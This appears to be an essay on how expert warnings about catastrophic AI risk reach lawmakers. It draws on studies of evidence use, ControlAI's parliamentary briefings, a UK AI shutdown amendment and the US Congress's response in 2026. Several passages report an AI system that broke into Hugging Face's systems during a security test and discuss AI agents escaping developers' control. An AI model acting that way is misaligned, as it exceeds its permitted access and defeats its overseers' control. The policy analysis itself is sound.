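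Only about 2% of the legislators contacted for the survey responded, and it ended before ChatGPT appeared. The partisan division was still visible in September 2026, when most of the members of Congress who called for action after Coxon's warning were Democrats. An expert can keep party language out of her warning and still lose Republican votes when she asks for a binding rule. She would probably keep more of them by asking only for disclosure, as the sponsor in Idaho did after his first version met resistance, but she would get a weaker law.

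## Making a warning usable: requests, timing and repeated contact

A legislator can believe a warning and still do nothing because nobody has told her what she could do about it. A warning is actionable if it names a step the recipient has the power to take, there is still time to take it, and she can justify its drawbacks to people who object.

The orange terror alerts did not ask people to take any specific action. The March 2023 letter on AI asked for a six-month pause, but a government would have found the cost hard to defend.

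### One warning, three requests

Suppose the virologist takes her warning to three people: the legislator she wrote to before, a backbencher with no post in the government; the minister for technology; and the head of an agency that licenses companies selling synthetic DNA. The AI company still plans to release its model in the autumn.

| Recipient | What she can do | Time available | Request | Cost she must defend |
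|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbencher | Propose changes to a bill | Three weeks | Propose the attached amendment, which requires outside tests before release | A quarrel with the committee chair |
| Minister | Direct the government's own testers, and decide which amendments the government supports | Until the autumn | Have the testers examine the model now, and support the amendment | Complaints that she is driving AI companies abroad |
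| Regulator | Set conditions for companies that sell DNA | A few weeks for guidance, a year for a binding rule | Advise sellers now to check who is ordering dangerous sequences, and start work on a rule | Slower and more expensive orders for honest laboratories |

All three letters can use the same explanation, and only the last paragraph, which makes the request, has to change. If the virologist sends the regulator the text of the amendment, the regulator can do little more than forward it. The backbencher, if asked to stop the release, will probably send only a sympathetic reply.

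A request can pass all four tests and still be too small. Checks on DNA orders won't stop someone who already has the material, and no single official can prevent a company in another country from building a system that escapes control. An expert who believes that only a treaty would be enough can still ask a backbencher to question the minister about a treaty. But the expert should say that this is a first step, or the backbencher may think that asking the question has dealt with the problem.

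### Whether officials adopt what works

Economists have tested what officials do with good evidence when it is easy to act on. In late 2016, newly elected Brazilian mayors attended a convention in Brasília shortly before taking office. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited a random half of 1,818 of these mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter summarized trials of such letters, showed a template and gave each mayor a short printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, callers who did not know which mayors had been invited asked the municipalities whether they sent reminders.

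In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities used the letters. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came. The callers also found that tax officials in the invited municipalities had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the mayors had passed the information to their staff, perhaps with the printed brief.

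The session passed all four tests: it recommended a specific step, the mayors controlled local taxes, they had a full term ahead of them, and letters are cheap. It also had a trusted host, the national association of municipalities. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation to send letters, with no research behind it, might have worked just as well. The experiment shows that officials act on usable advice, but not how much the research contributed.

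A separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials shows more clearly that they cared about evidence. They gave up lottery tickets, worth about $36 on average, to learn the results of a study on programmes for young children. Most then moved their estimates towards the result, and they moved them further for large studies than for small ones, but by less than the difference in size justified. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no general preference for good news.

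Changing a belief is only part of changing a policy, as a study of American cities shows. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on 73 trials of reworded letters and emails, for example to get more people to pay overdue fines. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) later asked every city department whether it had kept using the new wording, and found that departments had done so after 27% of the trials.

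| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the new wording |
|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City created the message for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Largest effects (top third) | 38% |
| Smallest effects (bottom third) | 17% |
| City employee who worked on the trial still there | 33% |
| That employee had left | 19% |

The best predictor was whether the city had already been sending a similar letter or email before the trial. A city that had been only needed to change the text, while one that hadn't needed somebody to decide to send a letter at all, and usually nobody did. The gap between old and new messages was 55 percentage points, whereas researchers and consultants had predicted 11. It was as wide for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and it also appeared between departments of the same city.

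The strength of the evidence seemed to matter much less. Cities adopted 30% of the wordings with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had apparently made things worse. Wordings with larger effects were adopted more often, but with so few trials the difference could be chance, and the study can't rule out that evidence matters a fair amount. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt more of the successful messages, they mostly said leaders would have to make it a priority. They rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

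We can't predict from these percentages how a government will treat a warning about AI. The cities had volunteered for the trials and cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand, and they could see within months whether a letter worked. No trial can show that a safety rule has prevented an unprecedented catastrophe. AI companies also lobby against rules they dislike, while hardly anyone lobbies against a clearer parking fine. But a warning of mass death is more likely than a parking fine to get a leader's attention, which the city employees said they lacked.

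The finding about routines probably carries over, because officials have too little time whatever the subject. DellaVigna and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in the Brazilian data, where the session seems to have persuaded more mayors whose municipalities already sent reminders. An expert can therefore attach her request to something already under way. A committee considering a technology bill can add a clause far more easily than it can start a new bill, and an agency that already collects safety reports can add a question about AI models.

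### Access, timing and relationships

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies of what helps or hinders officials in using research. The most common obstacle was difficulty getting hold of the research, reported in 63 studies. Unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings were reported in 54, and bad timing or a lack of opportunity in 42. Access was also the factor most often reported to help, followed by collaboration between researchers and officials.

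These figures show how many studies mention a factor, not how much difference it makes. Most of the studies reported what people believed, and only 11 reported what a researcher saw officials do. Academics wrote nearly all of them, and academics whose work officials have ignored may prefer to blame the timing rather than the work. Most of the studies were also about health. Still, the virologist's case would fit these findings. If the aide had known her for a year, he might have asked for her view while colleagues were still drafting the bill, and she would not have needed to find an amendment in three weeks.

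Closer contact has a drawback, because an official who relies on one friendly expert will hear about the studies that expert likes. *Individual and institutional capacity-building for evidence-informed health policy-making in Iran* summarizes a 2002 review of interviews with health officials, which concluded that two-way personal communication might help them use research properly but might also encourage them to use it selectively.

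### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, the group that talks plainly to politicians about extinction, relies heavily on repeated contact and a single clear request. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains how she did this as one of its advisers in Britain between late 2024 and May 2025.

At first she looked for parliamentarians who were interested in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to people she had no connection with. When they didn't answer, she wrote again, often many times. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. She offered a 45-minute briefing and at the end asked for an introduction to a colleague.

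About 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Many parliamentarians were glad of the chance to ask what they called silly questions. One said that if a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, its board would stop it. García Martínez could respond by asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm. If she had only sent a letter, she would never have learned of the objection.

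She usually began with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and the list of people who signed it. She reasoned that nobody would accept such a claim from a campaign adviser alone, but that people who read the names would want to know the reasons for it. She then explained how developers train AI systems and why they don't fully understand the results. In these meetings, the famous signatures drew attention to her explanation but did not replace it.

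García Martínez also gave parliamentarians material to defend their decision. She brought newspaper articles, which they often asked to keep, and a poll commissioned by ControlAI in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which all have to pass safety checks. She kept her explanation short enough to remember and repeat, because members who support a campaign will have to tell colleagues why in their own words.

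Finally, she asked each parliamentarian to support ControlAI's campaign in public, and one in three did. She preferred to judge the meetings by this support and by offers of help, since parliamentarians are polite and rarely say so when a meeting hasn't been useful.

### What the signatures show

Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reported that by January 2026 the organization had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and had more than 110 British supporters. About half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. The 200 probably include about 50 people in Canada and Germany, where ControlAI had also begun work. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and ControlAI says its work led to both.

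The most detailed outside assessment is an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza (2026) and a co-author, but it is not fully independent. Both disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI could comment on the draft. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and more than 160 meetings, with about three people working on the British parliament and the devolved legislatures.

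ControlAI's "one in two" success rate is 48.5%, which leaves out people who signed before a meeting or without one. If all of the 160 or so meetings were with people who had not yet signed, that would be about 78 signatures, so around 45 of the 125 supporters must have signed without hearing a briefing first. The success rate was only one in three in May 2025. It may have risen because parliamentarians needed time and several reminders before signing, or because the briefings improved. News about AI may also have contributed, and it is easier to sign a list that already has a hundred names on it.

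The statement's wording also makes signing it easy to defend. It reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. A parliamentarian who signs publicly endorses a strong claim about security, but he does not say that he expects AI to kill everyone. If he belongs to the governing party, he can say that he is only holding it to its word. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of what he believes.

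These results show that politicians will discuss extinction with a stranger and sign a statement that mentions it. García Martínez says people told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording, but some did. Anyone can check who signed without relying on ControlAI's word.

The figures don't show how many signatures the briefings caused, because there was no comparison group. Roughly one in nine British parliamentarians accepted a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than the rest. Some might have signed after just an email or a frightening news story. The Brazilian study shows how misleading a missing comparison can be. If Hjort and colleagues had surveyed only the mayors who came, they would have found around 42% sending reminders and might have credited the session with all of it. The comparison group showed that about three-quarters of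 those mayors would have sent them anyway.

ControlAI could have made such a comparison with little extra effort. Three people can't write to every parliamentarian at once, so they had to start with some. If they had chosen the order at random, then after six months they could have compared signatures between the parliamentarians they had contacted and those still waiting.

lgonza and the co-author had no comparison group, so they compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that it was among the fastest and used few staff. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 members after sixteen months. The People's Pledge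 had wealthy backers and a sympathetic press, and the public already knew the issue, so ControlAI's result may still be more surprising. The campaigns also asked for very different things, so any ranking is rough.

How quickly a campaign collects names is also a poor guide to whether it will change the law. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law took three and a half years and had far more staff, but the government announced a bill within 18 months and Parliament passed it. That bill came from ministers, whom ControlAI has hardly reached. lgonza and the co-author found 530 recorded ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies over about the same sixteen months, and about one with ControlAI.

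### The shutdown amendment

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of ControlAI's supporters, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, with support from 11 members of three parties. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the organization worked with him on it.

The amendment, new clause 12, would have let the government take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk, and would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using the powers. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible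 causes of such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

The request suited backbenchers. The bill was already moving through Parliament and covered data centres, so members did not have to find time for a new bill. They could defend the clause to people who had never thought about superintelligence, because the risk of a cyberattack on the power grid would justify it.

The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Members voted on three other proposals and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They did not vote on new clause 12, and the bill passed its final stage in the Commons without a vote. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the House of Lords was still considering amendments in late August, so the bill was not yet law.

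Backbench amendments rarely succeed when a majority government does not support them. This one put a proposal into legal language that a minister could take up later, but its backbench supporters could not pass it alone.

### Meetings with congressional staff

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings about AI with US congressional staff. In Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he recalls expecting people to laugh at talk of extinction, but most didn't. The staff were busy, knew little about AI and were grateful to anyone who would answer basic questions.

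Many seemed worried about extinction and were glad that somebody else was working on the problem, but had no plans to act themselves. In Sorensen's terms, they had heard the warning and seemed to believe it, but did not see acting on it as their job. Only about one office in ten was considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's.

Staff often asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation. He had ideas for licensing the most advanced AI systems, but he had written them up as a paper of more than 20 pages, not a bill. Looking back, he would have brought a short draft law and a one-page summary. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding about four staff members, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill.

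ControlAI made a clear request and Wasil did not, but that difference alone may not explain ControlAI's success. The people Wasil met were staff, who can't publicly commit their employers to anything, and signing a statement is much easier than introducing a bill. Wasil also went to Washington partly to learn what offices thought, and was not running a campaign. Each account comes from the person who held the meetings. Both accounts indicate that politicians and their staff will listen, but that hardly any of them will work out for themselves what to do next.

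ControlAI now also briefs members of Congress and their staff, and asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. A member of Congress cannot impose one, but she can sponsor a national ban or press the president to negotiate, so the request becomes usable once it includes one of those steps.

A reader of Wasil's account complained that it never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader argued that a small share of members hold most of the power in Congress, and that those with the least are the easiest to meet. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important. A bill normally goes to a committee before the whole chamber can vote on it, and the chair largely decides which bills the committee discusses. Many bills die there because no member made them a priority. For the virologist, one conversation with the chair's aide could be more useful than ten with sympathetic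 members of other committees.

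## The warnings of September 2026 and the US Congress

In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI within days of a public warning. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models. Experts had given much the same warning since 2023 with less effect, so the episode helps show what makes politicians listen and what can then stop them from acting.

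### From a break-in to a White House lunch

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had caused the break-in at Hugging Face during a security test. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bipartisan House bills proposed by 23 July. One, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model that was out of control. The other, from a group of six members, would have independent auditors check the security of the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the incident showed why the National Security Agency should test such models before release, as he had proposed before the disclosure.

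Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, and several current employees backed his warning. By the next day, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were discussing a bill under which developers would test their models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with those talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill.

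Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The briefing would let members question experts about their reasons, but most of those calling for action had already spoken.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. But they disagreed about what Congress should do. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Commerce Committee talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

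The two most powerful Republicans refused to act. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". The next day President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

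On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. This shortcut fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he thought the rule might apply to search engines and medical software (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

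*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill and no committee would act before the election. The same day, Warner asked for unanimous consent for a different AI safety bill, and this time Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Trump also hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House that day. He signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia under which people inside and outside the companies would audit their safety. Congress played a back-seat role in the day's events, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes.

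### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January, and Trump can still veto the bills it passes.

House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer while they still had a majority, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-wrote the bill. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a safety bill that she and Obernolte had championed, and might go ahead without him. Her new version would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one and require companies to report more incidents.

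More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wanted a special Senate committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports his complaint that too little had come of the working group senators set up in 2023. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees made no sense. In the House, some Democrats about to become committee chairs lobbied against a similar plan. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which proposals could make it into a final law.

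Congress made progress on other AI questions in the same weeks. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both party leaders in the House supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. Members could act on both issues without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because voters notice electricity bills and Congress passes a defence bill every year.

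### Why politicians listened this time

The table compares the September warnings with three earlier occasions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had put his OpenAI shares at risk when he left, signed the 2024 letter.

| Occasion | Insider gave up or risked money | Company heads agreed | Recent serious incident | Election within six months | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | Yes | No | No | Hearings and a working group |
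| AI employees' letter, June 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No similar rush of calls for action |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Two bipartisan bills within days |
| Coxon, Amodei and others, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dozens of members called for action |

Politicians don't seem to respond mainly to sacrifice. Kokotajlo stood to lose a fortune in 2024 and knew the company well, but he didn't cause a similar rush. Coxon's lost shares may still have helped, because they gave journalists a simple story and made it harder to dismiss him as a salesman, but they can't have been enough on their own.

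Agreement among company heads wasn't enough either, because they had already signed the 2023 statement. Amodei's essay also appeared a day after Solender reported, on 11 September, that dozens of members had called for action, so it can explain why the subject stayed in the news but not the first reaction. The Anthropic employees are a better explanation, since they spoke up within a day or so of Coxon and said that they shared his fear. A member of Congress who suspected that Coxon was just one unhappy young man could see Coxon's colleagues confirming what he had said about them.

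Another explanation is that Coxon spoke plainly. Sam Silverman, a communications adviser quoted in Hindustan Times, said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Bengio and Russell testified to senators in 2023, but only to a subcommittee, so Silverman could be right about most members. If this explanation is correct, a clear statement from someone who builds the technology should succeed where long testimony fails. Coxon's statement did get more attention than Russell's careful account of King Midas.

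Although the post used plain words, it gave few reasons. Politicians responded to it within three days, before Coxon set out his argument more fully in October. If they had been responding to an explanation, most of them should have spoken after receiving one. As with the one-sentence statement of 2023, the conclusion spread before the reasons for it.

Lawmakers may have learned the reasons in another way. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes them as writing that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" that AI agents could wreak havoc on computer networks. This claim has evidence behind it and is much narrower than Coxon's,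 so a senator could accept it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

The proposals divided in a similar way. Those with sponsors from both parties mostly dealt with dangers supported by some evidence, such as agents breaking into networks or escaping their developers' control. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the larger warning with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, which drew support mainly from the left. Explanation may therefore affect what politicians are willing to put into a bill more than whether they pay attention. But a ban would cost companies far more than an audit, which is enough to explain much of the difference.

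There were only four occasions, and they differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed. AI had also changed. In 2023 most members knew it as a program that wrote poems and emails, but by 2026 it was writing software and carrying out long tasks alone. A warning identical to the 2023 statement might therefore have received more attention in 2026 even without a resignation or a break-in.

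### Events and policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gives events a larger role than arguments in making a new law possible. He describes three streams that develop more or less separately: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists keep ready, and politics, including elections and the national mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, and advocates have a short time to attach their proposal to the problem.

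In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which can open a policy window. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. After a large oil spill, for example, people who have wanted stricter rules for years can use the damage to argue for them.

As Kingdon's account predicts, several of the proposals were older than the incident. Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, and Warner had announced his testing plan before OpenAI's disclosure. The two House bills appeared within two days of the disclosure, so their sponsors had probably started writing them earlier. The incident gave all of these lawmakers a new reason to ask for a vote.

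Kingdon also expected windows to close quickly. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the policy window was "open, for now". A week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before the election "essentially shut".

Birkland's account fits less well. If the incident itself drew politicians' attention, they should have rushed to respond in late July, but they did so seven weeks later. The summer recess doesn't explain the delay, because members were also away when they responded to Coxon through social media, interviews and letters, all of which they could have used in July.

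One explanation that fits the dates is that the incident and the warnings each depended on the other for its effect. To most people, the July disclosure was a story about one technology company breaking into another by accident. Coxon and his colleagues interpreted it as a sign that the people who make these systems don't know how to control them. The incident gave their warning an example that anyone could look up, which the 2023 statement had lacked. Warnings and an incident had each produced less on their own, as one would expect if they reinforce each other, though the growing ability of AI could have produced the same pattern.

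An event doesn't guarantee a law either. Solender points out that when the parties cooperate on large bills now, it is usually after a crisis, and one of his examples is the gun safety law of 2022. But the Senate voted down wider background checks four months after a gunman killed twenty children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. A list of laws passed after crises leaves out cases like this one, in which no law followed.

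Kingdon's account is hard to prove wrong, which is a weakness. If Congress had passed a bill in September, people would have said the streams had come together, and since it didn't, they can say the political stream was missing. The account is more useful as advice that experts should have a draft ready before anything happens. By the week Coxon resigned, the governor of California had signed two laws on independent checks of AI models, which legislators had prepared before Coxon was publicly known.

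### What the election can explain

An approaching election gives politicians a reason to talk about whatever worries voters, and gives the opposition a reason to blame the party in power. If the election explains the response, most of the alarm should have come from Democrats. They should also have been more willing to make statements than to accept a weak compromise before November, because a party that expects to win a majority can write a stronger bill by waiting. Most of those who called for action after Coxon's post were Democrats, and many spoke of AI as something to deal with in 2027 if they won.

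The election doesn't explain the timing, since everyone had known its date for years. It also doesn't explain Luna, Hawley and Kennedy, whose party led both chambers and gained nothing from complaints that Congress was idle. Some of the industry's allies suggested that the warnings were a campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Even if they were, the campaign would have needed an audience ready to believe the warnings.

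An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, someone angry about her electricity bill and someone who fears human extinction could both give that answer. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports the figures (23% crucial and 33% major) as if voters had been asked only about data centres.

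Other evidence suggests that local worries mattered most. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports large majorities against building them nearby. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres before the election but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

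A Republican polling firm, Cygnal, got a very different number. Its founder said AI ranked last, at 1%, among the options for what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two polls may not conflict, because a voter can call AI a major factor when asked about it directly and still choose the cost of living from a list. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

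None of these polls shows that voters wanted a law against catastrophic risks in particular. An AP-NORC poll from September is a better sign of general unease. It found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, although they may have been worried about jobs, schools or fake videos. Politicians may act on the 56% anyway. If new members believe that voters elected them to control AI, that belief will affect what they do in January, even if it is wrong.

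### How far the warnings got

The September warnings got much further than most through the stages from being heard to being acted on. Members of Congress heard them within a day, and many said publicly that they were alarmed. Their statements are weak evidence of what they believed, as any politician's are, but a few members also acted. Hawley, for example, opened an investigation into OpenAI, even though doing so takes up staff time and annoys a powerful company.

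The warnings lost more of their effect at the next stage, when a politician has to see the danger as her own responsibility. Johnson spoke of a partnership with AI companies and played down his own role. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several committees in Congress have a claim to it but none is responsible for it. A special committee would have that responsibility, which is partly why the chairs who would lose some of their power resisted the idea.

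Members who did accept the responsibility chose different remedies. Those who wanted a "kill switch" disagreed about who should control it. Lieu and Moran wanted the government to be able to order a shutdown, while Kennedy wanted to leave the switch to the companies. Persuading both Lieu and Kennedy that AI could escape control would therefore not be enough to give them a bill that both would support. Senators working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers had published no text by mid-September.

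After Coxon's post, the House also had only four more scheduled days before the election. But in March 2020 Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency, so a short calendar is an obstacle only if congressional leaders want to keep to it.

We can infer little from the blocked bills about what most senators thought. When one senator objects to unanimous consent, the other 99 don't have to vote. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome opposition, and nobody knows whether Kennedy or Warner had them. The objections show that a warning can persuade many senators and still fail because one isn't persuaded, or is persuaded but dislikes the remedy.

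### The fear of losing to China

The warnings may have convinced the opponents that AI was dangerous. Johnson, for example, may have believed this but thought that falling behind China would be worse. If so, a fuller explanation of how AI could escape control would not have changed his mind, because he had already accepted the danger.

Johnson's words fit this quite well. He told CNN that losing the race would be "a threat to every single American", and later in the month he said he wanted a balance between innovation and oversight. He didn't claim the danger was imaginary. He also supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, as one would expect from someone worried about the race.

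Trump, by contrast, said he was not convinced, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. His record on China is mixed. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. He may think such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but most people who fear losing the race want to stop them. When the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, he said he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was ahead. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quotes him as saying "we're leading by a lot". A country that is far ahead risks less by spending a few weeks on safety testing than one that is about to be overtaken.

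AP suggests another motive, that Trump thinks the AI industry helps drive the American stock market. If so, he would resist a strict law whatever China did.

No single explanation fits the senators who blocked the two bills either. Paul objected to how much Kennedy's bill might cover. Cruz may have preferred his own bill to Warner's. He had called the danger scary in September, three weeks before he blocked Warner's bill, and in November he still hoped that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

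An expert could find out why each opponent objects by asking what would change his answer. Someone mainly worried about China should be more open to a two-week test, or to a rule that takes effect only when China adopts a similar one. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would still say no, and he is the one who needs to hear the evidence that it is real.
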